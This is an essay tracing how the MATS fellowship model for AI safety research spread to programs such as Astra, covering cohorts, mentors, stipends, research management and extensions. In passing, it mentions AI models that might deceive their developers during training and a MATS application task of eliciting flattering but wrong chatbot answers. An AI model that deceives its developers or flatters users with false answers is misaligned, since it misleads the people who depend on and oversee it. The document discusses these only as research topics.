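# How the MATS Model of Mentored Research Fellowships Spread Across AI Safety

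## What a mentored research fellowship is, and how to tell copying from coincidence

A mentored research fellowship is a fixed-length program in which people new to a field do research under an experienced researcher, usually with a stipend. The best-known example in AI safety is MATS, which began at Stanford in late 2021. MATS takes in a cohort (a group of participants who start and finish together), pairs them with mentors and pays them for a few months of research. Similar programs now run in Berkeley, London, Cambridge and continental Europe. Their organizers may have copied MATS or something older, or arrived at the same design on their own. The origin matters because the similarity is some evidence that the design works if a dozen organizers tried different things and all settled on it, but much weaker evidence if they copied one another or built what a single funder would pay for.

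AI safety research is work on preventing serious harm from AI systems, including harm from systems that pursue aims their developers never intended. The governance side deals with laws, company policies and international agreements, and the technical side with the systems themselves. In interpretability, a typical technical subject, researchers examine the inside of a trained neural network, the kind of program behind a chatbot, and try to work out how it arrives at its answers. *Apply to the Redwood Research Mechanistic Interpretability Experiment (REMIX)* (Nadeau, Xander123 and colleagues, 2022) explains why this is useful. Two models might behave equally well throughout training, one for the right reasons and the other because it is deceiving its developers, and examining their internals closely enough might tell them apart. The people who do this work are spread across different kinds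 of organizations. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues, 2025) has authors from AI companies, universities and small nonprofits, and one of them, Joseph Miller, lists MATS as an affiliation.

Newcomers had trouble getting in largely because there were so few people to learn from. Linda Linsefors, who started a volunteer-run program named AI Safety Camp in 2018, and a co-author listed among the camp's goals a way around the shortage of experts free to train or organize beginners. They then ran into the shortage themselves, since many of the senior researchers they asked for advice were slow to reply. Openings were still scarce three years later. When SERI (2021), the Stanford Existential Risks Initiative, opened its summer program to people outside Stanford, it advertised the places partly on the ground that junior researchers had few other options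 that summer. (An existential risk is one that threatens human extinction or a permanent collapse of civilization, and many people in this field count advanced AI among them.)

The shortage may have been due more to a lack of organization than to a lack of willing mentors. In 2020 the Future of Humanity Institute (FHI), an Oxford research institute, ran a summer fellowship. According to *Review of FHI's Summer Research Fellowship 2020*, the organizers found 18 mentors for 24 fellows by asking people they knew, and they thought at least ten more would have agreed if there had been a fellow on the right topic. This is not a typical case, since an Oxford institute probably gets quicker replies than a group of volunteers does.

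The programs are now hard to enter. In the discussion under *AI safety undervalues founders*, the essay's author, who helps run MATS, put its acceptance rate at 33% in the summer of 2022 and 4.3% in the summer of 2025 (about 7% of those who completed every stage of the application). *Roadmap through AI safety programs for early-career technical researchers*, a 2026 guide for applicants, reports on anecdotal evidence that the median person accepted to a full-time, paid fellowship already has a first-author paper at a leading machine learning conference, or something equivalent. If so, fellows who are new to AI safety usually have research experience already.

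Other routes serve some of the same purposes. A course gives an overview, and the two that the *Roadmap* places first take five and six days. A bootcamp teaches technical skills through exercises whose answers the teachers already know. An intern does supervised work, but on whatever the employer needs, and only if the employer has a project and a manager to spare. A PhD offers full supervised research, but it takes several years and requires finding a department with a suitable supervisor. *AI Safety Research Camp*, the proposal that led to AI Safety Camp, recommended the camp partly as a cheap way to find out whether research suits a person, but acknowledged that it could not fully replace a degree.

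A mentored research fellowship gives a beginner an open research question and regular access to someone who has worked on similar ones, and ends within months. A program's name is a poor guide to whether it fits this description. SERI called its ten-week summer program an internship in 2021 and a fellowship in 2022.

FHI's organizers expected participants to benefit mainly from changed career plans, new contacts and skills, rather than from the finished paper. Their fellows rated each part of the program on a scale where "harmful" counted as −1 and "very valuable" as 2. Mentoring scored highest at 1.73, followed by introductions to FHI researchers at 1.67. Talks organized for the fellows scored 1.08 and the final presentations 1.00. These ratings come from at most 27 people in a remote program during a pandemic, but they suggest that the most valuable parts were the mentor and the network,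 which courses and bootcamps provide least.

### Programs before MATS and beside it

The first AI Safety Camp met from April 12 to 22, 2018, in a hostel on Gran Canaria. Participants proposed the topics, formed five teams and prepared online for about six weeks before spending ten days together. The teams had no teachers but could write to outside advisers. AI Safety Camp's *AISC 1* lists 20 participants and a cost of €579 per person. A second camp followed in Prague that October, with seven weeks of preparation and ten days on site. AI Safety Camp later ran as a four-month virtual program, and its tenth edition ran from January to April 2025.

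The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit, offered shorter workshops. MIRI's *AI Risk for Computer Scientists* describes free four-day workshops, known as AIRCS, in Bodega Bay, California. Staff from MIRI and the Center for Applied Rationality, which teaches reasoning techniques, ran talks, classes, discussions and walks. In a forum post for the organizers, colm gave the length as five days and the frequency as about one workshop every two months. The most recent workshops took place in late 2019 and early 2020. They introduced participants to the problem and to possible lines of research, but did not include the research itself.

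Redwood Research, an AI safety lab in Berkeley, started two programs shortly after MATS began. The first was a bootcamp called MLAB. Redwood's *Apply to the ML for Alignment Bootcamp (MLAB) in Berkeley* announced a three-week session from January 3 to 22, 2022, organized with Lightcone Infrastructure, and 28 people took part. Redwood's *Apply to the second ML for Alignment Bootcamp (MLAB 2) in Berkeley* offered about 40 places in another three-week session, from August 15 to September 2. Participants programmed in pairs for about eight hours a day, rebuilding language models such as GPT-2 from scratch. Redwood covered their travel, food and housing, and hired three participants and three teaching assistants after the first session.

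REMIX, a month-long program in the winter of 2022–23, moved from exercises to research. Redwood Research planned for 30 to 50 paid participants to spend a week on training modeled on MLAB, then work in small groups tracing how a language model produces a particular behavior. It told applicants that its own staff would direct the research by default. REMIX therefore had pay, a cohort and supervision, but everyone worked on one laboratory's agenda, whereas MATS offered a choice of mentors.

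The summer programs of university groups concerned with existential risk were closer to the later fellowships. The Stanford Daily's *Stanford Existential Risk Initiative tackles global threats* (2020) reported SERI's launch in May 2020, with $7,500 stipends for undergraduate summer projects. Open Philanthropy, the largest philanthropic funder of AI safety (renamed Coefficient Giving in 2025), was to fund 10 to 20 projects. Applicants had to find their own mentor. In 2021 the program was virtual, lasted ten weeks and took applicants from anywhere. The following year SERI (2022) offered a paid, in-person, ten-week program in Berkeley between June and August, covering nuclear, biological and climate risks as well as AI. The program still exists. CISAC's *Stanford Existential Risks Initiative Summer Fellowship* lists ten full-time weeks with a mentor for the summer of 2026. CERI, the Cambridge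 Existential Risks Initiative, ran its own paid, in-person, ten-week fellowship from July to September 2022, and by 2023 it was called ERA Cambridge.

FHI's 2020 fellowship ran for six weeks, from July 13 to August 24, with 27 fellows chosen from about 300 applicants. It replaced a summer fellowship at the Centre for Effective Altruism, an organization that promotes using evidence to decide how to do good. That program lasted six weeks in 2018, which fellows said was too short. The organizers extended it to eight weeks in 2019, and fellows still said it was too short. FHI did not repeat its fellowship in 2021, and its staff offered to help run SERI's instead.

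The Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI) has offered fellowships for longer than MATS has. Its 2019 annual report, written when it was part of FHI at Oxford, mentions a Governance of AI Fellowship. GovAI left Oxford in 2021 and became an independent nonprofit. Its summer and winter fellowships last three months. Each fellow has a primary mentor and, according to GovAI's *Summer Fellowship 2024*, spends the first week or two exploring topics before settling on a proposal. The format seems to have changed little since then, judging by GovAI's *UK Winter Fellowship 2026 Wrap-Up* (2026), which covers the January to April round.

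### Five explanations and the evidence that would favor each

In *The Iron Cage Revisited* (1983), the sociologists Paul DiMaggio and Walter Powell described three kinds of isomorphism, or processes that make organizations alike. Coercive isomorphism comes from pressure by those an organization depends on. For example, every restaurant in a town installs a separate handwashing sink because the health inspector will close any that doesn't. Mimetic isomorphism is imitation under uncertainty, as when someone opening a first café doesn't know what will sell and copies the menu of the busy one down the street. Normative isomorphism comes from shared training and professional networks. Nurses at two hospitals with no contact may hand over patients in the same way because they all learned it at the same college. DiMaggio and Powell argued that such pressures can make organizations alike whether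 or not the shared form works any better.

Two fellowships can share a feature even if neither copied the other. One explanation is common ancestry, where both took the feature from an older program, much as bats and whales inherited the same bones in wing and flipper from an early mammal. Organizers may also invent the same design separately because they face the same constraint, such as busy mentors or the length of a university vacation. Sharks and dolphins similarly evolved the same outline separately because it suits moving fast through water.

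Coercion by funders should leave traces in grant documents. A call for proposals that required a stipend would be good evidence, and so would a program that added an office or a final report because a funder asked for one. Payment alone is weaker evidence. For example, Open Philanthropy recommended $210,000 to the Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative (BERI) for stipends at SERI's summer fellowship, which shows where the money came from but not that anyone required stipends. A funder can also shape a field by backing proposals that look familiar. The grant documents would then contain no such requirement, and the evidence would be in the rejected applications, which outsiders seldom see.

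The best sign of imitation is explicit borrowing, as when an organizer says where an idea came from or reuses a curriculum or a name. MLAB drew imitators almost at once. A reader replied to Redwood's call for the second round with thoughts of an unofficial version in Finland, and by February 2023 the Cambridge ML for Alignment Bootcamp (CaMLAB) was taking applications. Shared arbitrary details are better evidence of copying than shared useful ones. Two programs may each decide to pay fellows because fellows need the income, but if their application forms share an odd phrase, they have probably been in contact.

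Evidence that programs are alike because of shared training and networks would include alumni who go on to found or staff other programs, and features that appear soon after someone who knew them from elsewhere joins. Among the early programs, for example, participants from Gran Canaria went on to organize the Prague camp. But programs in a small field will have overlapping staff whatever the reason for their similarity, so the timing of a change is better evidence than the overlap.

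Showing that programs inherited a feature from a common ancestor requires a documented predecessor that already had it. MATS has a plausible line of descent. The Centre for Effective Altruism's fellowships led to FHI's, FHI's staff offered their help to SERI in 2021, and MATS began at SERI later that year. FHI's 2020 program already had a cohort, a mentor for nearly every fellow, roughly weekly meetings and closing presentations. The line may go back much further than 2018, because universities had by then run mentored summer research programs for undergraduates for decades.

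If a shared constraint explains a feature, the feature should appear among organizers who had no contact with each other, and it should be weaker where the constraint is weaker. GovAI is a useful case because its fellowship existed by 2019, so its organizers cannot have taken the original idea from MATS. It is not a clean test, since GovAI belonged to the Future of Humanity Institute (FHI), whose staff later offered to help SERI. Organizers facing the same constraint can also usually respond in more than one way. AI Safety Camp and FHI were both short of experienced researchers, but the camp built a program without teachers while FHI asked for mentors.

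The Stanford and Cambridge initiatives show how hard it can be to tell copying from coincidence. Both offered ten paid weeks of in-person research in the summer of 2022, and the Cambridge name, which differs from Stanford's by one word, suggests imitation. But Cambridge already had the *Summer Research Internship* at its Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER), which offered 8 to 12 paid weeks in 2019. BERI funded those stipends and also received the grant for SERI's, so a funder's influence is also possible. And ten weeks is about what a student can spare between summer exams and the autumn term. A ten-week paid summer program fits all of these explanations, so only more specific evidence, such as a planning document or a change in length that followed a grant, could distinguish them.

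## How MATS built its program, 2021 to 2026

SERI ran the first version of MATS as a six-week trial in late 2021, with one mentor, Evan Hubinger, a researcher at MIRI. MATS stood for "ML Alignment Theory Scholars". ML is machine learning, and alignment is the problem of making AI systems pursue the aims their developers intend. The organizers used "theory" to mean reasoning about alignment from first principles rather than running experiments.

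To find participants, the organizers asked discussion leaders from AGI Safety Fundamentals, an introductory reading course, to suggest promising people, and then interviewed them. The trial was paid and took ten hours a week. Participants worked through Hubinger's reading list, and each chose a piece of alignment research from a selection he had made, usually a post on the Alignment Forum, a website for technical discussion. They wrote a distillation, or clearer explanation, of the piece and expanded on it. The organizers planned to publish 10 to 15 of these in December and asked readers to comment. Hubinger would judge each one and decide who went on to two months of original research, alone or in a team, on a problem from his list.

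MATS started with a mentor and found people for him to supervise, whereas SERI's 2020 summer program had left applicants to find their own mentors. The organizers wanted to help people move from finishing a reading group to working on alignment part-time or full-time, and they hoped to add more mentors later. Open Philanthropy, which funded the first round, described it as a two-month program of research under a mentor's supervision. *MATS Alumni Impact Analysis* (2024) counts that winter's round as the first MATS program, so the summer 2022 round was the second.

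### The summer 2022 design

*SERI ML Alignment Theory Scholars Program 2022* (2022), the announcement of the second round, listed six mentors. SERI was looking for people who knew about as much as the reading course taught, had done some technical research in any field and wanted a career in alignment. Applicants could apply to several mentors but had to answer each mentor's own questions. SERI had asked the mentors to write questions that would identify people they would be happy to supervise.

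The application questions could take a long time to answer. In the summer of 2023, for example, one mentor asked applicants to spend about ten hours on a small open problem in interpretability and show how far they had got. Another asked them for a set of questions that would lead a chatbot to give friendly but wrong answers, and then to spend several hours testing models on those questions and record the work.

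Successful applicants in 2022 started with four weeks of online reading and group discussion, from June 6 to July 1, at about ten hours a week. From July 4 to 15 they did a "research sprint", a trial project with a mentor to see whether applicant and mentor worked well together. If it went well, they spent eight weeks in Berkeley, from July 25 to September 16, doing research full-time. SERI offered $6,000 for completing the reading and the sprint and another $16,000 at the end of the program. It also covered housing, office space and events with local researchers. Mentors could recommend promising participants, then called "scholars", for further funding.

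The third round, that winter, kept this outline but extended the online training to six weeks and the list of mentors to 17. Applicants applied to streams, as the organizers now called the parts of the program organized around each mentor or research agenda. Mentors were to meet their scholars for one or two hours a week and choose the research direction at first, and scholars would gradually take over that choice.

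### Why the organizers designed it this way

The 2022 announcement explained most of these choices, and the main reason was that mentors' time limited how many people the program could train. Mentoring an unsuitable participant left less time for better ones and for the mentor's own research. The organizers wrote that they would rather risk rejecting a strong applicant than admitting a weak one. This is why MATS had the difficult questions and the sprint, and why the organizers called the program "mentor-centered". They were willing to change its structure to suit a mentor, and mentors could leave whenever they wanted.

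The organizers believed that people learn alignment research fastest by working one-to-one with a mentor, and that reading alone works less well for many of them. They preferred beginners to spend the first few months on the mentor's research agenda, partly because beginners could then make up for some of the mentor's time by working as research assistants. But they wanted mentors to have different agendas, because nobody knew which approach to alignment would succeed, and a program that backed several would not fail completely if one approach failed. *How MATS addresses mass movement building concerns* describes the program's aim since that summer as "parallelizing" the field, or getting many people to work on different problems at once, as far as the supply of mentors and talent allows.

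The organizers justified the pay, housing and office separately. They thought many capable people stayed out of alignment research because they had no contacts who could mentor them, had no peers to discuss research with, or couldn't afford the financial risk. A stipend reduces that risk, and living and working with a cohort provides peers. The organizers said the housing and office they provided in the first round had already led to good collaborations. Many potential contacts also worked in Berkeley. Open Philanthropy's *Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative SERI MATS Program* describes connecting scholars with the alignment researchers there as one purpose of the second round.

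Later evidence only partly supports the argument about mentor time. Rocket, Gil and colleagues (2023), who ran MATS and reviewed its summer 2023 program, repeated that mentor time was the main bottleneck, but they also reported that a shortage of money had limited the number of scholars, so staff had to ration places among the mentors. In the winter of 2023–24, MATS again could not afford as many scholars as its mentors wanted. In a survey that winter, 95% of mentors said that another scholar would have taken time away from their own projects. But they were willing to give up that time, and in both rounds money limited the number of scholars before mentor time did. FHI's organizers also thought they had not used up the supply of willing mentors.

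Scholars also helped their mentors less than the organizers had hoped. In the winter of 2023–24, MATS asked mentors what they expected to gain from mentoring and what they did gain. Most benefits matched expectations, but far fewer mentors said the program had advanced their own research agenda than had expected it to. MATS thought first-time mentors had expected too much of a ten-week program. This seems plausible, since a new scholar may need most of that time to become useful.

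### From coaching to research management

By the summer of 2023 MATS had a team of five coaches called Scholar Support, which helped scholars with planning, productivity and career decisions. According to Rocket and colleagues, MATS employed the coaches because mentors often had only an hour or two a week for each scholar, needed that time for technical questions, and weren't necessarily good at career advice. Another reason they gave was that scholars might hide problems from a mentor whose opinion helped decide whether they could stay on. MATS therefore kept conversations with the coaches confidential from mentors and anyone else who evaluated scholars.

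Of the 60 scholars that summer, 49 met a coach at least once, but ten people accounted for half the hours. At the end of the program, MATS asked those who had used the service what size of grant they would have valued as much as the meetings. The median answer was $750 and the average was $3,705. One scholar answered $40,000 and confirmed that it was not a typo. If about 30 people answered, as the totals for a related question suggest, that answer raised the average by about $1,250. The median is therefore a better guide to what the coaching was worth to a typical user.

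Because of confidentiality, mentors didn't hear about problems that the coaches knew of, and the coaches didn't always know what the mentors wanted. When two scholars with the same mentor saw different coaches, nobody was well placed to notice a problem they shared. In the autumn of 2023, a MATS staff member in London and one of the mentors, Ethan Perez, tried a different arrangement. The staff member met each of Perez's scholars every week and asked how the project was going, what was holding it up, whether they needed more computing power and whether they had feedback for Perez. Perez then received a weekly summary. He reported that these summaries gave him almost all the value of his own one-to-one check-ins.

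MATS called this research management, and from the winter of 2023–24 offered it in place of most of the coaching. MATS planned to pass information to mentors only with the scholar's consent. Even so, scholars lost some of the protection that Rocket and colleagues had thought important, because the person they confided in now also worked with their mentor.

MATS surveyed scholars and mentors at the end of that round. Of the 63 scholars, 56 completed the final survey, and 92% of these had met a research manager at least once. The median scholar valued the meetings at $1,000, and the median mentor valued them at $3,000. In answer to separate questions, the median scholar reported accomplishing 10% more because of research management and gaining ten productive hours. These answers are hard to reconcile, because the ten-week research phase came to 400 hours at 40 hours a week, and ten hours is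 only 2.5% of that. Better decisions about what to work on could explain some of the difference, but people probably also can't estimate such effects accurately. MATS didn't randomly assign any scholars to go without a research manager, so there is no firmer figure to check the estimates against.

The survey is better evidence that research managers did work the mentors would otherwise have left undone. All the mentors who answered said they could have provided some of the same value themselves, but 57% said they probably would not have spent the time. Only 7% of scholars thought their mentor would have been both willing to provide the support and better at it. The most common complaint was about the managers' qualifications, and 40% of mentors with a research manager suggested that the managers could use more research experience. MATS made research experience a key factor in its next round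 of hiring.

The median scholar still described research management as a small portion of the value of MATS, and mentorship and the office as significant portions. Mentorship was the most valuable part for 38% of scholars, and half of the others named their fellow scholars. FHI's fellows had also put mentoring first in 2020. The office may have mattered mostly because of the people in it, since scholars who took part remotely reported smaller gains in professional contacts.

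How much scholars valued their mentor also seemed to depend on whom they already knew. In the summer of 2023, scholars who would otherwise have worked at an alignment organization attributed more of the program's value to their mentor than other scholars did. Rocket and colleagues inferred that people with existing contacts gained less from the cohort and the Berkeley community. The evidence from 60 scholars is only suggestive, but it gives some support to the original argument that newcomers lack peers as well as teachers.

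### The written plan, the symposium and the shrinking curriculum

By the summer of 2023, every scholar had two assignments. Halfway through the research phase, they submitted a research plan that described a way AI could cause serious harm, how their research might help prevent it, and what they would do next. At the end, they gave a ten-minute talk to other scholars and local researchers at a one-day symposium. A staff member and seven former scholars graded the plans, and the audience graded the talks. In the winter, MATS extended the symposium to two days so that people no longer had to choose between simultaneous talks.

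The plan was meant to teach scholars to think about why their research mattered, but it also helped MATS decide who should receive more support and gave scholars material for grant applications. Many of them went on to apply to the Long-Term Future Fund (LTFF), which makes grants to individual researchers. To prepare them, MATS designed the winter version of the plan around the LTFF's application form. The fund therefore influenced the program's design, although nothing suggests that it asked for the change. At the start of the winter round, 69% of scholars lacked confidence in writing a grant proposal, and by the end 82% felt confident.

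MATS replaced or cut back some of its teaching. In the summer of 2023, the four weeks of preparation included a general course called Alignment 201, with four discussion meetings. About a quarter of scholars attended none of them, and only about 15% attended all four. Many mentors had assigned their own reading, and some told their scholars to give the course low priority. That winter, MATS replaced the course with seven weekly discussions about AI safety strategy, held during the research phase. Over half the scholars wanted fewer discussions, and MATS decided to make them opt-in. It also cut guest seminars from 23 to 12 because attendance had been poor.

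The research sprint became less common too. In the summer of 2023, only two mentors used the preparatory phase to eliminate people. The following winter, only Neel Nanda, who supervises interpretability research, kept the sprint. He admitted 30 people to several weeks of online training, had them work in pairs for a two-week sprint, and chose ten of them for the research phase, mainly based on their work in the sprint. He could keep this demanding selection process because the program let mentors run their streams differently.

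### The extension, London and independence from Stanford

Eight or ten weeks is a short time to finish a research project, and fellows at the Centre for Effective Altruism had made the same complaint about programs of similar length. MATS kept its main program short but offered some scholars a second period of support.

The extension gained a London base after the summer 2022 program. Open Philanthropy paid Conjecture, an AI safety company, to provide an office there for scholars who had started in Berkeley, and supported the same arrangement for the third cohort. Immigration rules were one reason for choosing London. Scholars from abroad could usually stay in the United States for no more than three months, but they could do independent research in Britain for up to six. From autumn 2023, the London scholars worked at the London Initiative for Safe AI (LISA), a shared office. Ryan Kidd,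 who co-founded MATS and now runs it, also co-founded LISA, according to MATS.

Admission to the extension depended on the mentor's endorsement, the grade for the research plan and whether the scholar had obtained outside funding, which MATS treated as an independent assessment of the scholar's work. In the summer 2023 round, 33 scholars applied and 25 got in, of whom 16 went to LISA. After the winter 2023–24 round, MATS accepted 36 of 50 applicants. Their extension lasted four months, from April to July 2024, with less frequent help from mentors and very little set structure.

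Sixteen scholars answered a MATS survey at the end of the 2024 extension, and 18 took part in surveys and interviews about five months later. Almost all had applied because they had only begun to make progress during the main program and were still far from publishable results. About 75% went on to publish something, such as a paper, a forum post or software. MATS reported that 57% had a peer-reviewed paper but was inconsistent about whether this meant 57% of everyone or only of those who had published. Each survey missed at least half the group, and people who had published may have been more willing to reply, so the true figures could well be lower.

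Research management seems to have helped more in the extension than in the main program, largely because mentors were less involved. But some junior scholars didn't know what they could ask a research manager for, and others missed the company they had had in Berkeley. In one case, nobody realized that new scholars were building on an earlier scholar's project, and they spent several weeks on work that an introduction could have saved them. When asked about their own output, a third of the scholars said they had fallen short of their goals, a third said they had met them, and a third said they had exceeded them.

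Over time the extension became a normal part of the program. In 2023, 25 scholars continued into it, or 42% of their cohort, and in 2024, 36 did, or 57%. When MATS advertised the summer 2026 program, it said about 75% of fellows continued. By then the extension lasted 6 to 12 months, so most fellows now spend longer in it than in the main program.

MATS also separated from Stanford during this period. Open Philanthropy still described the program as a collaboration with SERI when it funded the summer 2023 cohort. After that cohort ended, Rocket and colleagues called the program "formerly SERI MATS" and gave its full name as "ML Alignment & Theory Scholars". With the ampersand, the name also covered research that was not theoretical. About a third of that summer's final projects were demonstrations or evaluations, which test what an AI system can do or tends to do. MATS's *Financial Transparency*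 dates its legal independence to 2024. Until then its fiscal sponsor was BERI, an existing charity that received and managed money for MATS while it had no legal status of its own. MATS is now a charity itself and has a separate company in Britain.

### The program in 2026

MATS ran a 12-week program from June to August 2026 and started a 10-week one, its first autumn cohort, on September 28 as part of a move to three cohorts a year. *MATS Winter 2027 applications are now open* (2026) announced another 12-week program from January 19 to April 10, 2027. Most of the summer fellows were to work in Berkeley. *MATS Summer 2026 Fellow*, a listing for applicants, described London as an option for those with a British mentor and a fallback for those who could not get an American visa. MATS prefers fellows to attend in person but makes exceptions for outstanding candidates.

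The pay fell and then partly recovered. The weekly figures below exclude payments for preparatory training. They assume a 40-hour week where MATS gave an hourly rate, and divide the total by the number of weeks where it gave a total.

| Program | Weeks of full-time research | Stipend per week |
|---|---:|---:|
| Summer 2022 | 8 | $2,000 |
| Winter 2022–23 | 8 | $2,000 |
| Summer 2023 | 8 | $1,600 |
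| Winter 2023–24 | 10 | $1,200 |
| Summer 2026 | 12 | $1,250 |
| Autumn 2026 | 10 | $1,250 |
| Winter 2027 | 12 | $1,600 |

The stipend cut in the winter of 2023–24 followed a survey of former scholars. On average they would have taken part for $13.50 an hour, and 35% would have taken part for nothing. MATS and its partner AI Safety Support, which paid the stipends, settled on $30 an hour, enough to satisfy 85% of those surveyed. The saving paid for about 18 more scholars. MATS acknowledged that the survey could not include anyone the earlier rate had deterred from applying, and it heard of one person who would have applied for more money. Constellation, an AI safety office in Berkeley that ran two programs of its own that winter, chose the same rate soon afterwards. The matching rate is good evidence that the two organizations were in contact, but not that one copied the rest of the other's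 program design.

Fellows also receive a budget for compute, the computing power needed to train and test AI models. The budget was $1,000 a week for summer 2026, or $12,000 in total, and $2,000 a week for autumn. For winter 2027, the limit is about $4,000 a week in technical subjects and about $2,000 a week in others. MATS also provides meals and housing, or money for housing in London. It covers travel and, where necessary, a J-1 visa, the US visa for exchange visitors.

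Mentors now see applicants later in the selection process than they did in 2022. According to MATS, applicants first go through a general evaluation and, in some subjects, a standardized test. Those who pass then apply to individual streams and rank them. The first application for the autumn 2026 program took an hour or two. MATS began moving toward central screening in the winter of 2023–24, when it paid a company to test applicants' programming skills, though it could afford to test only 20% to 32% of each mentor's applicants. Central screening saves mentors time, as the original design was meant to do. But staff now reject some people before any mentor has read their work, which makes the program a little less mentor-centered than its founders intended.

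MATS's *Advance your career in AI alignment & security* lists seven tracks, which group streams by broad subject. The theory track is closest to the work the founders had in mind in 2021. Another covers experiments with AI models, including interpretability, evaluations and AI control, which is the study of how to use an AI system safely even if it might be working against its users. There are also tracks for governance, for forecasting and strategy, and for the security of the hardware and software that AI runs on. The two newest tracks, added in autumn 2026, cover biological risks and founding new organizations. Experienced founders and program directors mentor some of the projects in the founding track, where a participant might create a new fellowship program like MATS itself.

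MATS grew from one mentor in 2021 to 15 mentors and 60 scholars in the summer of 2023. When it opened applications for the summer of 2026, it counted 446 fellows and more than 100 mentors since it began, and by September it reported 631 participants in total. If both totals count people in the same way, 185 joined within about nine months. MATS has also created a residency that gives researchers 6 to 24 months to pursue a longer research agenda.

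### The features of the template

MATS added some of these features only after its first year, and a program can have most of them without having all. MATS still described mentorship, research management, an office, financial support and a closing symposium as parts of the program in 2026. The template consists of:

1. **A cohort.** Participants start and finish together, so that newcomers have peers as well as a supervisor.
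2. **Mentor matching.** The program recruits the mentors, and applicants compete for places with a particular mentor or research area.
3. **A stipend.** Fellows can work on their research full-time, usually with some help towards housing, travel or compute.
4. **A shared office.** Fellows from different streams work in the same place, preferably near established researchers.
5. **Research management.** A member of staff other than the mentor meets fellows regularly and helps them plan and finish their projects.
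6. **A final output.** Each fellow or team presents or publishes the research, sometimes after submitting a written plan partway through.
7. **An extension.** Selected fellows receive several more months of funding, mentorship and office space to complete their work.

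## The Astra Fellowship and the fellowships of Anthropic and OpenAI

Constellation, the office that had chosen the same pay rate as MATS, ran the Astra Fellowship in Berkeley in the winter of 2023–24, at the same time as MATS. It advertised the fellowship in the autumn of 2023 in *Apply to the Constellation Visiting Researcher Program and Astra Fellowship*. About 20 fellows were to spend 12 weeks, from January 8 to April 1, 2024, doing AI safety research with experienced advisers. Constellation offered about 20 more places, for nearly eight weeks, to visiting researchers who would continue their own work from its office. It covered housing and travel for both groups and also paid the Astra fellows a stipend.

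Constellation had already helped run MLAB and REMIX, Redwood Research's bootcamp and month-long research program, and it said that over 15 people from its past programs now worked on AI safety at places such as Anthropic, OpenAI and Redwood. REMIX had followed only Redwood's agenda, whereas Astra's advisers came from several organizations and worked on different problems, as MATS mentors did. Constellation may have taken the idea of using advisers from several organizations from MATS, but it would also occur to anyone running an office where researchers from many organizations work.

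### The choice between Astra and MATS

Both programs were recruiting for the same season, so a reader of the announcement asked why anyone would prefer one to the other. Constellation answered that the main differences were the advisers and the location. The programs shared a few advisers, but most were different, and Astra fellows would be able to talk to the researchers who regularly worked from Constellation. Constellation didn't mention any difference in how the programs trained people. It was trying to attract applicants and would have had good reason to point out anything new in the design, so it probably thought the format was much the same.

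In a longer answer, Ryan Kidd of MATS compared the program to an accelerated PhD rather than an internship, because it tried to prepare scholars to lead their own research and offered a four-month extension. Its cohort of 50 to 60 people worked on a wide range of research agendas, with support from experienced staff. He also mentioned the three cohorts MATS had already completed and an alumni network that had produced several new organizations, including Apollo, which tests AI models for dangerous behavior.

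Kidd was promoting his own program, but he told some applicants to choose Astra. MATS had no mentors in AI governance that winter, while Astra had Daniel Kokotajlo and Richard Ngo, among others. Only Astra had advisers from Open Philanthropy, who worked on broad questions about how AI might change the world, and from ARC Evals, which tested AI models for dangerous abilities. People interested in AI ethics could work with Rob Long.

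Buck Shlegeris, Ethan Perez, Evan Hubinger and Owain Evans were mentoring in both MATS and Astra. Hubinger had been the only mentor in the first MATS round, and Perez was trying out research management with his MATS scholars that autumn. Astra therefore began with advisers who knew the MATS design firsthand. They could have passed on what they had learned without anyone at Constellation deciding to copy MATS.

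Another reader was disappointed by the range of advisers because most seemed to work on interpretability or on evaluations and demonstrations, or to think about alignment much as Paul Christiano did. Christiano founded the Alignment Research Center, which ARC Evals was part of, and is known for his work on training AI systems with human feedback and on supervising them when people can't easily check the results. A second commenter suggested that the missing areas included agent foundations, the mathematical study of what it means for a system to have goals and act on them. John Wentworth, Scott Garrabrant and Abram Demski work in this area.

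The second commenter only partly agreed with the complaint, since some of the advisers seemed to be interested in s-risks (risks of suffering on an enormous scale), and the very few researchers in agent foundations may not have been free to advise anyone. Constellation said that it might add a few advisers and that some had chosen not to appear on its website. Still, an office that looks for advisers among the people who already use it will probably choose a list that reflects their interests. Astra also had fewer places than MATS, so it had less room to support a range of research agendas.

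### Astra's present form

Constellation appears to have waited two years before running Astra again. It opened applications for the next round on August 28, 2025, and within a week a university department had forwarded the call to its doctoral students (USC Viterbi's *[PhD] Berkeley Constellation Astra Fellowship Opportunity* (2025)). According to the calendar in Constellation's *Astra Fellowship*, the main program ran from January 5 to March 31, 2026, with an extension until the end of June.

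For the following round, from September 2026 to February 2027, Constellation advertised a single five-month program with two streams. The empirical stream is for machine learning research on alignment, AI control, evaluations and scalable oversight, the study of how to supervise AI systems on work that people can't easily check. The other stream is for strategy and governance. Fellows in both receive $8,400 a month and meet a mentor and a research manager every week. According to Constellation's *Astra Fellowship Empirical Stream*, fellows in that stream also get up to $15,000 a month for compute. Those in the strategy and governance stream get $2,000 to attend workshops and conferences.

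Astra and MATS now differ less in format than Kidd described in 2023. Two of the advantages he claimed for MATS were support staff and an extension, but Astra now has research managers and offered an extension in the spring of 2026. MATS has since added the governance track it lacked. The two programs also use the same building in London. Constellation offers fellows based in Britain a place at LISA, where MATS scholars have done their extensions since 2023.

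The streams differ in how much freedom they give fellows. In the empirical stream, host organizations pitch projects at the start, and each fellow settles on one with a mentor. Most strategy fellows also work on their mentor's priorities. But according to Constellation's *Astra Fellowship Strategy and Governance Stream*, a small number can do independent research on a topic Constellation considers exceptionally important, such as how to prevent a concentration of power. Constellation sets a high bar for these places.

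Selection for the empirical stream starts with a written application, followed by a coding test and a reference check, then work tests and an interview. In the strategy stream, mentors set their own work tests or ask for writing samples. Constellation requires at least two references for either stream and encourages applicants to include someone from its network. Asking for a reference from its network is an easy way to assess applicants, but it favors people who already have contacts in the field, and the founders of MATS had wanted to reach people without such contacts.

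Constellation says that applicants don't need previous experience in AI safety. That seems more realistic for the empirical stream than for the strategy stream. The empirical stream asks for strong programming skills and a basic knowledge of machine learning and AI safety, although some mentors want more. For the strategy stream, Constellation expects the strongest applicants to be deeply familiar with catastrophic risks from AI and able to set their own research agenda, which few beginners could do.

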